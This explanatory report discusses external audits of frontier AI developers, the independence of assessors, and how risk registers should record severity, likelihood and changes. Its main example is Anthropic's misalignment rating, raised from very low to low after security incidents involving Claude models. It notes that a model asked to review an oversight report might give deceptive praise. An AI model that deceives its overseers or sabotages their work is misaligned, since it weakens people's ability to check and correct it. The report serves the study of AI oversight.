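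Ziosi and colleagues describe early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block bad results. Proposed remedies include shared funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. METR expects different terms for its future work with Anthropic, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking full external reviews.

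Anthropic also gave Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal documents and asked it to review the August report. The model called the report mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported and objected to the omission of the most informative incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published it. The model's praise is weak evidence, since a deceptive model might have offered it as well as an honest one. The criticisms are more useful because people with access to the same documents can check them.

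### Severity, likelihood and a record of changes

Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how to express severity and likelihood for the most advanced AI. The EU's code of practice lets companies rate a risk with a single word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of probabilities with a range of losses in euros. Two companies could therefore both follow the code and publish ratings that can't be compared.

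It is also unclear how to combine the ratings for different risks into a judgement about a whole model. Ziosi and colleagues ask whether one unacceptable risk should make the model unacceptable, however well it rates on the others. Most developers' frameworks leave this question open.

Their advice on registers is more concrete. A register should record the scope and assumptions behind each entry, how the company identified the risk, and every change from one version to the next. For Anthropic's misalignment rating, such an entry might read:

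> Anthropic rated this risk low as of August 2026, up from very low, mainly because of security incidents involving Claude models. The rating covers models in use up to 15 July 2026, including the unreleased Model 2. The category was called "Sabotage" until this edition. METR reviewed the written argument but not the underlying records.
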